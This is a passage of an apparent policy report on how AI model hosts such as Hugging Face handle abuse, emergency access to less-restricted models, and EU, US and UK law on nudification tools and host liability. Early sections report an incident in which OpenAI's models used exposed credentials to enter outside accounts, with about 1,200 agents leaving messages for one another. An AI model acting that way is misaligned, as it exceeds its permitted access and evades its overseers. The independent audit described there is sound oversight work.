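The incident also shows how late a developer's warning can come. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16, after the public disclosure, but only to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them after the breach, and OpenAI realised only then that the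 two companies were investigating the same incident.

A rule that developers must warn hosts within a day of discovering an incident would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI discovered its part a week after the attack ended. Developers also have to monitor their own tests closely enough to catch incidents in time to report them. OpenAI later found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and said it would notify those services directly.

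People drew different conclusions from the refusals. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a company under attack can't have its tools refusing to work or getting its account flagged. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, describing the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready.

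Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its account of the refusals is specific and there is little reason to doubt it. But the account covers only one company's experience in one incident, and the same open model would have helped an attacker just as readily. The case for giving known defenders a way past the safeguards is therefore much stronger than the case for removing them for everybody.

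### Emergency access

OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes that gave approved security teams models with fewer refusals, but OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the breach. One could fairly reply to Hugging Face that a company of its size and exposure should have applied earlier.

Enrolment might not have solved the problem, though. PromptArmor points out that Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, so at best it would have helped with one of the two models Hugging Face tried. Applying during the attack would also have been slow, because Anthropic has aimed to decide within two business days. An application sent on Monday, July 13 might not have received an answer until Wednesday.

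Approval can also conflict with a company's privacy terms. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with zero-retention contracts. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reported possible limits on zero-retention customers in OpenAI's programme too. A provider that relaxes its safeguards understandably wants to see how its model is then used. But a victim's logs may contain working passwords, which it has good reason not to give another company during a breach.

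Anthropic later extended its programme to all the main cloud services, although Bedrock customers also need Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The programme still requires data retention from members, except for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos.

A customer that reaches the model through another company may not know whom to ask about a block. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* explains that these blocks come from Anthropic, even when a programmer runs into them in Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor can pass on the application but isn't a party to the programme and sets none of its terms. A host in the same position can't lift a block for its own customers, even when their problem is urgent.

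In *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, argues that the provider refused because it couldn't check who was asking. OpenMined proposes a technical method that would let a victim prove that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised security team was analysing them. The provider could then make a narrow exception.

OpenMined is promoting its own technology, and the proposal has a weakness. The intruder in the July breach gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's internal systems, and an attacker with that much control might be able to produce the same proof or steal the security team's login. The provider would also need to confirm the request with a known person through a channel outside the victim's network, such as a phone call to a number agreed in advance.

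Emergency access for hosts could work roughly as follows:

1. The host and the model's provider agree on the terms before anything happens, including who may ask for access and how the provider will confirm their identity at any hour.
2. The exception covers every model the host would need, including the newest ones, and starts within an hour of confirmation.
3. The models may analyse records that the host supplies but still refuse to write new attacks or run anything against outside systems.
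4. The host removes live passwords from the records first, and the provider keeps a sealed copy of the session for later review.
5. Automatic account suspension is off for the duration, and access ends after a fixed period, such as three days, unless both sides renew it.

The third condition would be the hardest to enforce, because a good explanation of how an attack works also helps attackers. Limiting the exception to hosts and other organisations that many people depend on would reduce this risk.

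Hugging Face's advice to keep a model ready is sensible for a large host. A volunteer archive probably couldn't afford to run GLM-5.2, so it would depend more on emergency access or on renting machines from a company it trusts. It would have to arrange either one before an attack.

### What outsiders can learn about a host

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about the models a host stores. Chakraborti and colleagues collected their data through Hugging Face's public programming interface without special permission, and Stokel-Walker could count uncensored models because uploaders had tagged them. A host can end this access by changing its interface, so a written commitment to maintain it would be an easy and useful form of transparency.

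Researchers can learn almost nothing from public data about what people ask the models to do, so AI Forensics had to build its own Spaces. Four other kinds of access could each supply a different part of the missing information.

| Kind of access | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Numbers of complaints, removals, appeals and mistakes | Abuse that the host never noticed |
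| Vetted researcher access | How common abusive requests are and how many accounts send them | Internal decisions, and anything the host didn't record |
| Regulator inspection | Ignored complaints, internal messages and what managers knew | Problems the regulator didn't think to ask about |
| Independent audit | Whether filters and procedures work as the host claims | Anything outside the agreed scope |

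Transparency reports are the easiest to produce but the hardest to check. Civitai's reports to Thorn gave a total for blocked uploads that was lower than an earlier total, and readers could not find out why. A host could make its numbers more useful by also publishing the totals they are drawn from, so that readers know whether it removed 200 apps out of 300 tested or out of 300,000.

Researcher access is better for measuring abuse, and it doesn't require hosts to hand over every request. If 1% of requests to an image editor were attempts to undress somebody, researchers could usually measure that share to within 0.2 percentage points from a random sample of 10,000 requests (1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.002). If hosts replaced each account name with a random code, researchers could also tell whether the requests came from a few persistent people or from thousands, which AI Forensics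 could not do.

The images are a serious obstacle because some would show real victims, including children, and researchers could break the law by holding them. The host could instead run the researchers' software on its own machines and give them only the totals. Researchers would then have to trust that the host had chosen the sample fairly, unless an auditor checked this.

Hosts may also have no requests to sample, because a Space may not log them and some cloud customers have zero-retention contracts. Hosts shouldn't start storing everyone's photographs just so researchers can study them later. A filter could instead classify each request as it arrives, update a running total and discard the picture.

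A regulator can obtain information that no researcher would get, if the law gives it the power. Suppose a host publicly reports 50 complaints about undressing apps. An inspector could read the complaints, check how long the host took to handle each one and find out whether managers had rejected a filter that staff proposed. But much of this would be confidential, so the public might learn only whether the regulator took action.

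The investigation of the July breach shows what an independent audit can achieve. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how its models had behaved. ChinaTalk reports that they published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. According to Breached.Company, the investigators worked on site and took no payment. Breached.Company had to correct its earlier story of a single agent acting over a weekend; the reports described around 1,200 agents, some of which had left messages for one another.

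OpenAI agreed to this after a public embarrassment. The investigation concerned a developer's models, not a host's everyday handling of abuse, so an audit of Hugging Face would need a different scope. Auditors could submit test complaints, try to upload files the company had already banned, and check whether it applied the same rule to similar models. They would also need to interview the people who make decisions about complaints and bans.

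Anyone inspecting a model's use also has to go to the company that holds the records. An audit of Anthropic wouldn't reveal what customers ask Claude to do on Bedrock, because those records stay with Amazon. If customers store the records themselves, even Amazon may not have them, and the inspector would have to approach each customer separately.

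## What the law requires of hosts

As of December 2026, neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general law for model hosts. Regulators and courts have to apply laws about online platforms, AI products and sexual images, which seldom mention model files. EU law protects a host from liability until the host learns that it is storing something illegal. US law often protects a host even after a complaint. The UK has made it a crime to supply certain AI tools.

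### Conditional immunity in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) treats a company that stores information at its users' request as a hosting service. Under Article 6, the company isn't liable for illegal information it doesn't know about, as long as it quickly removes or blocks the information once it does know. In a claim for damages, the company also loses this protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent.

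A host does not lose this immunity by voluntarily looking for illegal material. But EU countries cannot require it to monitor everything it stores or to search for illegal activity, so no EU government could order Hugging Face to screen all three million of its models. A court can still order a host to take down one item and keep identical copies off its site, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a 2019 case against Facebook.

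Every hosting service must let people report illegal material electronically. A proper notice includes the reasons the item is illegal and its exact location. The notice counts as giving the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Bouchaud and Semenzin shared their findings with Hugging Face before publishing them, but a general finding that popular image editors undress people probably isn't enough, because a notice has to identify particular Spaces and the reasons each one is illegal.

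A host that removes or restricts an item must give the uploader its reasons. Online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' material to the public, have additional duties. They must accept appeals for at least six months after a decision, and they must suspend users who frequently upload obviously illegal material. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from these additional duties, so a small volunteer archive would have to answer notices but wouldn't need an appeals system.

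Hugging Face seems to accept that it is an online platform. Its content policy commits it to taking part when EU users bring a dispute to a certified outside body, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*.

### The 45-million-user threshold

The DSA adds duties for platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Once the European Commission designates such a platform as "very large", the platform must assess the serious risks its service creates, reduce them, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes enforcement as shared between the Commission and national regulators. The Commission alone enforces the extra duties, and national regulators supervise smaller platforms.

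As far as the public record shows, the Commission hasn't designated Hugging Face. The company has 18 million users worldwide, well short of the threshold, but this figure doesn't establish whether it meets the threshold because the DSA also counts people who browse without an account. The DSA excludes incidental use through another service's links or search results, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. Platforms must publish their EU user figures every six months. The European Commission (2025) has reviewed whether designation by user numbers works well.

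The misuse of Grok, the AI tool built into the social network X, shows why the difference matters. DSA Observatory's *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026) cites an estimate of three million sexualised images in 11 days, over 20,000 of them showing minors. Because X is a very large platform, the Commission could investigate whether it had assessed and reduced this risk. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the investigation opened on January 26, 2026.

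The Commission couldn't use the same rules against Hugging Face without first designating it. In July 2026, the Commission said it was examining the AI Forensics findings and pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

### Is a model file "illegal content"?

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity". A model file is information, so the definition can include one. But the DSA doesn't say which information is illegal, so a model file is illegal content only if another law forbids it.

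Existing laws on sexual images apply directly to a sample picture on a model's page, but they are harder to apply to the model's weights. A lawyer could argue that a model trained on abuse images contains those images, but nobody can open the file and see one. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women doesn't help much either, because it requires countries to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them with the public, and doesn't address the tools used to make them.

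Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned some systems that produce these pictures. If putting a system on the market is unlawful, a file that offers that system to the public is plausibly illegal "in relation to an activity". No court appears to have tested this argument.

Article 6 protects a host against liability for information that a user provided. That covers the code of a Space, but it may not cover a picture the Space generates, because the picture is new and was made on Hugging Face's own machines. The immunity also doesn't apply when the uploader acts under the host's authority, so it gives Hugging Face little protection for a Space that an employee built at work.

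A host can also lose immunity by taking too active a role. In a 2011 case about eBay, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace isn't neutral if it helps sellers by improving or promoting their offers. In 2021 it held that YouTube's automatic indexing and recommendations weren't enough to give YouTube knowledge of specific illegal videos. By this reasoning, Hugging Face's default ranking is probably safe, but recommendations chosen by staff would be riskier.

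The court's December 2025 ruling in Russmedia may worry hosts more. Somebody had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services on an advertising site. The court ruled that the site couldn't use hosting immunity to avoid its duties under data protection law, and that it should have checked advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them. A model page that offers nude pictures of a named woman is similar in some ways, though a court might decide that a repository has less control over its pages than an advertising site does.

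### Provider, deployer and distributor

The AI Act regulates AI as a product, so a company's duties depend on its role in supplying that product. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A distributor passes on a system that another party provided. The Act treats a model as only part of a system, which also needs other components, such as an interface.

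Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is the model's provider. On this reading, Alibaba, not Hugging Face, is the provider of the Qwen editor. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out.

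Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant, which roughly means using more than a third of the original training compute (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). Training a LoRA takes far less, so the maker of an undressing add-on would almost never count as the provider of a general-purpose model, however harmful the add-on is.

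The law is less clear about cloud services. The Commission's earlier draft listed offering a model through a cloud computing service as one way to put it on the market, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That could mean only that a developer who lists a model on Amazon's Bedrock has put it on the market, not that Amazon has. Amazon is plainly the provider of its own models, but it is harder to call it the provider of a model it sells under the developer's name.

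If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market may become the provider instead, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A host that only stores the model file doesn't do this, but one that turns the model into its own product could take on duties the developer had avoided.

For most general-purpose models, these duties concern documentation and copyright. They don't require anyone to stop a model from undressing people.

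### The bans of December 2, 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records Parliament's final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

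A provider breaks the rules if its system meets either of two tests. The first is whether the provider intends the system to produce the banned material. Under the AI Act, a provider's instructions and advertising help establish its intent, so a page that promises to "undress anyone" would be strong evidence. A tool for making sexual pictures of consenting adults can still be lawful, but its provider should have a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

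The second test covers systems with another purpose, such as ordinary image editors, and asks three questions:

1. Is the banned material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works?
2. Can a user get that result without significant technical modification?
3. Does the system lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct any misuse that people observe or report?

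If all three conditions are met, the provider may not put the system on the market. Based on Bouchaud and Semenzin's tests, many image editors would probably meet the first two, so the outcome would depend on the third.

The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on notices. The safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably make the material less likely, and they must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider that keeps control of its system, for example by offering it through a website, could also track misuse. If someone gets around the safeguards, any correction has to be reasonable for the way the provider released the system. The text gives open-source releases as an example, evidently because a developer can't repair copies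 on other people's computers.

The rule for deployers is narrower, banning them from using a system for the purpose of producing the material. A shop that edits product photographs with a poorly protected tool doesn't break this rule, even if the tool's provider breaks theirs, and neither does a deployer whose system produces a nude picture by accident. Because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, someone who uses a system at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph may fall outside the ban, which would leave the case to national criminal law.

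The ban on intimate material also doesn't cover cartoons or pictures of people nobody could identify, and it allows edits that don't expose more of an already exposed body. Cooley notes that the ban doesn't exempt systems already on the market.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the bans. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. For large companies, the limit is the greater of the two, which is the 7% figure once turnover passes €500 million. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, regulators might use Nvidia's turnover to calculate Hugging Face's limit.

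### Why a repository's position is uncertain

The regulation bans placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. "Placing on the market" means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The uploader usually does this. But a hobbyist who shares a free add-on may not be acting commercially, in which case the add-on might have no legal provider.

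It would be hard to argue from the AI Act and the DSA that Hugging Face must find a banned system before anyone reports it. Hugging Face acts commercially and arguably distributes what it stores, but the AI Act's bans don't mention later distribution, and its specific duties for distributors apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act also leaves the DSA's hosting immunity in place.

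It is also unclear whether model weights alone count as an AI system. The AI Act suggests they don't, since a model needs other components to become one. Yet the 2026 regulation refers to AI systems released as open source, which implies that some downloads count. A package with weights, code and a simple interface probably would. A LoRA that does nothing until somebody loads it into an editor probably wouldn't, although loading it may be too easy to count as a "significant technical modification" of that editor.

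The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* argues that the ban will miss its target because the tools are available on Hugging Face without any app. This criticism is fair for weights but less so for Spaces, because a Space has a model and an interface and is therefore an AI system in the ordinary sense. The Space's author would usually be its provider. Hugging Face could become the provider of a Space it built itself, and a regulator might argue that it helps put other people's Spaces into service by running them. The deployer rule is unlikely to apply to Hugging Face, since it doesn't run Spaces in order to produce the banned material.

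Guidance hasn't resolved these questions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) predates the new bans and doesn't cover them, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans the day the bans took effect and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. The example in its 2025 guidelines, which makes the uploader the provider, concerns general-purpose models and doesn't settle what duties a host has for a complete system.

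On December 2 the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, under the DSA, how they prevent undressing apps from spreading. Its announcement doesn't name Hugging Face. National authorities could act under EU product law without first deciding whether Hugging Face is a provider, because that law lets them order an online service to remove or restrict an offer if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would work. Whether they do so depends on which authority takes up the case, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as "highly fragmented and decentralized".

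### Section 230 and AI outputs in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Unlike the DSA's protection, this immunity doesn't depend on how the service responds to complaints, so a host that ignores a report usually stays immune. The law also protects a host that removes offensive material in good faith. The main exceptions are federal criminal prosecutions and intellectual property claims.

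A stored model is probably "information" from another person, the uploader. A victim might argue that the case is about a dangerous product, not publishing. That argument has worked in some cases, including a 2021 appeal in which parents blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed for encouraging dangerous driving. But Snap designed that feature, whereas a repository doesn't design the models its users upload.

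The dispute over AI outputs is about whether the service helped to create them, because Section 230 gives a service no immunity for information it helped to create or develop, even "in part". A chatbot or image editor produces new content, which is why Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 wouldn't protect AI output. The Court decided that case on other grounds. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said it doesn't cover generative AI.

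Those who favour immunity reply that the user writes the prompt and supplies the photograph, so the software is a neutral tool. Some courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Hugging Face might fare better than OpenAI under this test, because it only supplied the computer and didn't train the model or write the Space. A victim would answer that Hugging Face's computer generated the picture, and that this was the main contribution.

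Federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they actually know of it. They don't have to search for it.

### The 48-hour rule and California's AB 621

The Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of a person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required covered platforms to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these removal rules.

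A covered platform is a public website or app that mainly provides a forum for user-generated content, or that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate pictures. The law's examples of user content include images, videos and games, but not AI models. Hugging Face could still qualify because users upload nearly all of its content, although the company might argue that a software archive isn't a "forum".

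Even if Hugging Face is covered, the duty applies only to pictures. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself among a model's sample images could demand that the picture be removed, but the model that made it could stay up. If a Space shows a picture only to the person who requested it, it is unclear whether anyone has published anything she could report.

California's AB 621, in force since January 1, 2026, comes closer to regulating hosts. It lets victims and public prosecutors sue people who knowingly help create or spread sexual deepfakes. It also covers companies that supply services such as hosting or payment processing to deepfake pornography sites. If such a company receives enough evidence of what a site does and is still supplying it 30 days later, the law presumes that the company knowingly helped.

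A Space built to undress people looks much like such a site, and it runs on Hugging Face's machines. A general-purpose image editor looks much less like one. A download page falls in between, since people can use the file without further service from the host. Hugging Face would almost certainly argue that Section 230 overrides the state law. This defence is stronger for the stored file than for the running Space.

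### Why frontier-AI laws bind developers

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of these companies must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

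Neither law gives these duties to a company that only stores or runs a model somebody else trained. Legislators wanted to regulate decisions about training and testing, which a host doesn't make. Several hosts, such as Amazon and Google, are also large developers, but the laws would apply to them because of the models they train, not the catalogues they run. The laws also address disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, not the kind of risk posed by an image editor that undresses people. Such an editor is also unlikely to meet the computing threshold.

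### Britain's offences for AI tools

The UK regulates the tools more directly. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on April 29. Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images. According to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026), the section took effect on June 29, 2026.

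The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence as covering tools that "can generate" such images. The statute is narrower, because a tool has to be for that use. An add-on advertised for undressing people fits this wording, but the general Qwen editor probably doesn't, even if it would carry out the same instruction. It is harder to say whether a host supplies a tool that a stranger uploaded for that use, and this will probably depend on what the host knew. The Home Office's October guidance on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), is non-statutory advice for the police.

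A separate provision, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), targets tools made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The official text still marked it as "prospective" in July 2026, meaning ministers had not yet brought it into force. A host doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was when the user provided it, and if it promptly removed or blocked the file after finding out. This is a criminal-law version of notice and action, although the host could also find out from its own checks.

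Both offences can apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. Section 250 of the Act makes it easier to hold a company responsible for crimes its senior managers commit in their jobs (Kingsley Napley, 2026). If a senior manager knew about an undressing tool and decided to keep it on the site, the company could be criminally liable for that decision.

British law also applies to end users. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) notes that only magistrates' courts can try this offence, so the penalties are fairly low. In South Korea, the maximum sentence for creating such an image is seven years in prison.

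### How far the Online Safety Act reaches

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which one user can encounter content that another user uploaded or created. It applies to foreign companies if they have many users in Britain or target the British market. The Act very likely covers Hugging Face. Every covered service, whatever its size, must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it, whereas the DSA requires risk assessments only from very large platforms.

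The Act defines content to include "data of any description", which easily covers model weights. But its test for illegal content refers to words, images, speech or sounds that amount to a crime, and a file of numbers isn't obviously any of these. British law, too, therefore covers illegal images more clearly than the tools used to make them, though the new criminal offences partly fill this gap.

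The Act applies more easily to Spaces. In a November 2024 letter, the regulator Ofcom explained that if a site lets users build chatbots and offer them to other users, the Act treats the chatbots' output as user-generated content. A Space is also an AI tool that one user builds for others, so the pictures it generates may well count too. Ofcom added that services whose AI tools can generate pornography must check users' ages. This would be difficult for Hugging Face, because it lets people use many Spaces without logging in.

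The 2026 Act adds a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images after a report. DSIT's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a technology ministry memorandum, explains that the duty covers search engines as well as services with user content. In April, the government proposed a version that required "proportionate systems and processes" for taking the images down (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Under that wording, a regulator would look at how a host handles reports in general as well as single mistakes.

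Services must also stop people from uploading the images again, and AI chatbots are due to come under the illegal-content rules, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Like the Take It Down Act, the 48-hour duty applies to images, so a complaint about a model has to rely on the new offences or the general duties.

### One undressing tool under three systems

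Suppose an anonymous user uploads a modified image editor to Hugging Face and advertises on its page that it removes clothes from photographs. Three weeks later, another user builds a free Space with it. A woman discovers that a colleague has used the Space on a photograph of her and sends Hugging Face links to both pages.

In the EU, Hugging Face has a good defence for storing the file until she complains. After that, the file's advertised purpose makes its illegality fairly easy to see, so the safe course is to remove it quickly and tell the uploader why. In the United States, the company could probably leave the file up without losing a civil case. In Britain, it could be prosecuted for supplying the file if it keeps it available after reading the complaint.

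The Space weakens Hugging Face's position in every legal system, because the company is now running the tool. The table gives its likely position in each, though no court has yet ruled on a case like this.

| Law | Stored for download | Served as a Space |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Immune until it knows the file is illegal, then must act quickly | Same for the Space's code; doubtful for the pictures it generates |
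| EU, AI Act bans | Uploader is the likelier provider; bare weights may not be a system | Space is a system; its author is the likelier provider, and the host's role is unsettled |
| US, Section 230 | Probably immune from most civil claims | Disputed, because the host's machines create the picture |
| US, Take It Down Act | Covers sample pictures on the page, not the model | Covers published pictures, probably not private results |
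| California, AB 621 | Possible risk, with a strong Section 230 defence | Greater risk if it keeps running the Space 30 days after receiving evidence |
| UK, new tool offence | Possible crime if it knowingly keeps supplying the file | Same, with more evidence of supply |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Must assess risks; unclear whether weights are illegal content | Pictures may count as user content, and age checks may apply |

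If the file is instead an ordinary editor with no sexual branding, the British tool offence and AB 621 hardly apply. Only the EU's second test remains a significant constraint, because it doesn't depend on anyone intending abuse. The outcome would depend on whether the editor's provider had added reasonable safeguards. The developer could have trained them into the model, and the Space's author could have added a filter. Hugging Face would come under that test only if a regulator treated it as the provider.

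A host can't easily follow a different rule in each place. It could block the file only for visitors in Britain, but they could get around this with a VPN (software that hides a user's location), and copies could return from countries where the file stayed up. Removing a tool that advertises undressing worldwide after the first well-founded complaint would be simpler and would affect lawful users very little.

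## When a host should answer for harm

Europe, America and Britain treat the undressing tool differently partly because their legislators chose different liability rules, of which there are roughly four. Under immunity, a host never pays for harm that other people do with a model. Under liability after notice, it pays only for harm that follows a valid complaint it failed to act on. Under a reasonable-care rule, which lawyers call negligence, it pays if it skipped precautions that a sensible host would have taken. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was.

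We can compare these rules by asking what a host that cares only about profit would do under each. Suppose an image editor brings society 100 units of benefit a year. The host earns 2, and misuse causes an expected harm of 10 to the people pictured. A filter would cost the host 1 and cut the harm to 2. Society gains 90 from the editor without the filter (100 − 10) and 97 with it (100 − 2 − 1).

Now suppose the host also carries an add-on that people use mainly for abuse. It brings a benefit of 5 and a harm of 50, and again earns the host 2. Society would be better off by 45 without it. All these numbers are invented.

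### Immunity

A host that is immune from liability keeps both models and leaves out the filter, because adding it would do nothing for the host except halve its profit on the editor. Real hosts do somewhat better because they also worry about customers, staff and payment companies, as Civitai showed when it banned models of real people.

The classic defence of immunity comes from a 1997 American appeal, *Zeran v. America Online*. An anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on them, and Zeran received a stream of abusive calls. The court held that America Online was immune even though Zeran had complained. It reasoned that a service facing liability for what it leaves up, but not for what it takes down, will remove whatever anyone complains about. Eric Goldman (2019) adds in *Why Section 230 Is Better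 Than the First Amendment* that immunity lets a service end a weak lawsuit early, before legal costs force it to settle, which matters most to small hosts.

Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes (2017) reply in *The Internet Will Not Break* that immunity protects sites that encourage abuse as well as sites that try to stop it. They would keep the protection only for services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses. Their objection is hard to answer in the case of the abusive add-on, which stays online under immunity even though almost everyone but its users would be better off without it.

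### Liability after notice

Under this rule, the host acts as if it were immune until it receives a valid complaint. If one arrives halfway through the year, the editor would earn only 1 more unit of revenue but cause 5 more units of harm, so the host removes it. Society loses a very useful tool for the rest of the year. A law could avoid most of this loss by letting the host add a filter instead of removing the editor.

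The EU's hosting rules follow this approach, and many open-source groups defend something close to it. Its great advantage is that the host doesn't have to guess which of its models are harmful. But complaints can be wrong, so a host that removed everything on request would make many mistakes. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) studied a sample from more than 108 million copyright complaints, most of them about Google's search results. Nearly a third of the sample were of questionable validity, and about one in 25 targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work.

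The main objection on victims' behalf is that few of them know which model to complain about. The rule would at least give hosts a financial reason to act on a precise complaint. Hugging Face, for instance, would have risked paying for harm done with any unlawful deepfake models it left up after Transformer sent it links.

### Reasonable care

A host that must take reasonable care adds the filter to the editor, because it earns 1 with the filter but would earn 2 and owe 10 without it. Society gets 97, the most under any of the four rules for this model.

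The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of the test in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, allowing for how likely the harm is. Here the filter costs 1 and prevents harm of 8. Citron and Wittes's proposal relies on a similar idea, as does Chau and He's landlord argument.

*Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) identifies a weakness of the rule. Courts usually consider how carefully someone acted, and less often whether they should have acted at all. Suppose a filter on the abusive add-on costs 1 and cuts its harm from 50 to 40. If the court considers only filters, the host installs one, keeps the add-on and earns 1, while society loses 36 (5 − 40 − 1). The rule works here only if reasonable care can include declining to offer the add-on.

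### Strict liability

A strictly liable host removes the abusive add-on without any argument about filters. It also removes the editor, because the expected harm of 10 exceeds the host's revenue of 2. Even with the filter, the host would lose 1 (2 − 1 − 2) by keeping the editor. Society loses a gain of 97 because the host would have to pay for all the harm while receiving only a fiftieth of the benefit.

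*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) defends strict liability for companies that train and deploy advanced AI. Under a negligence rule, a victim has to identify a precaution the company should have taken, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make the most capable systems safe. Strict liability leaves the company to work out which precautions to take, since it knows more about its own system. EU countries are due to apply a form of strict liability to defective software sold from December 9, 2026, but free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

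Weil's argument applies better to developers than to hosts, which can often do little about a stored file except remove it. Charging users more would help, though Hugging Face stores public models for free. A host that earned 5 from the editor could pay for the filter and the remaining harm and still make a profit of 2.

Shavell later pointed out another limit, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company can't lose more than it owns. A volunteer archive with assets of 3 has the same financial reason to avoid a harm of 50 as a harm of 3, and victims of the larger harm would go mostly uncompensated. Compulsory insurance could fix this, but the premiums might force the archive to close.

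The table assumes that a valid complaint arrives halfway through the year, and that reasonable care includes refusing the add-on.

| Rule | Editor | Society's gain | Abusive add-on | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Keeps it, no filter | 90 | Keeps it | −45 |
| Liability after notice | Removes it after the complaint | 45 | Removes it after the complaint | −22.5 |
| Reasonable care | Keeps it with the filter | 97 | Refuses it | 0 |
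| Strict liability | Removes it | 0 | Removes it | 0 |

The care rule does best here partly because the court in the example has perfect information. Strict liability would look better if the host received more of the benefit, as a company does when it sells access to an undressing service it built itself. Immunity would look better if the host hosted only useful models that cause little harm.

### What counts as reasonable care

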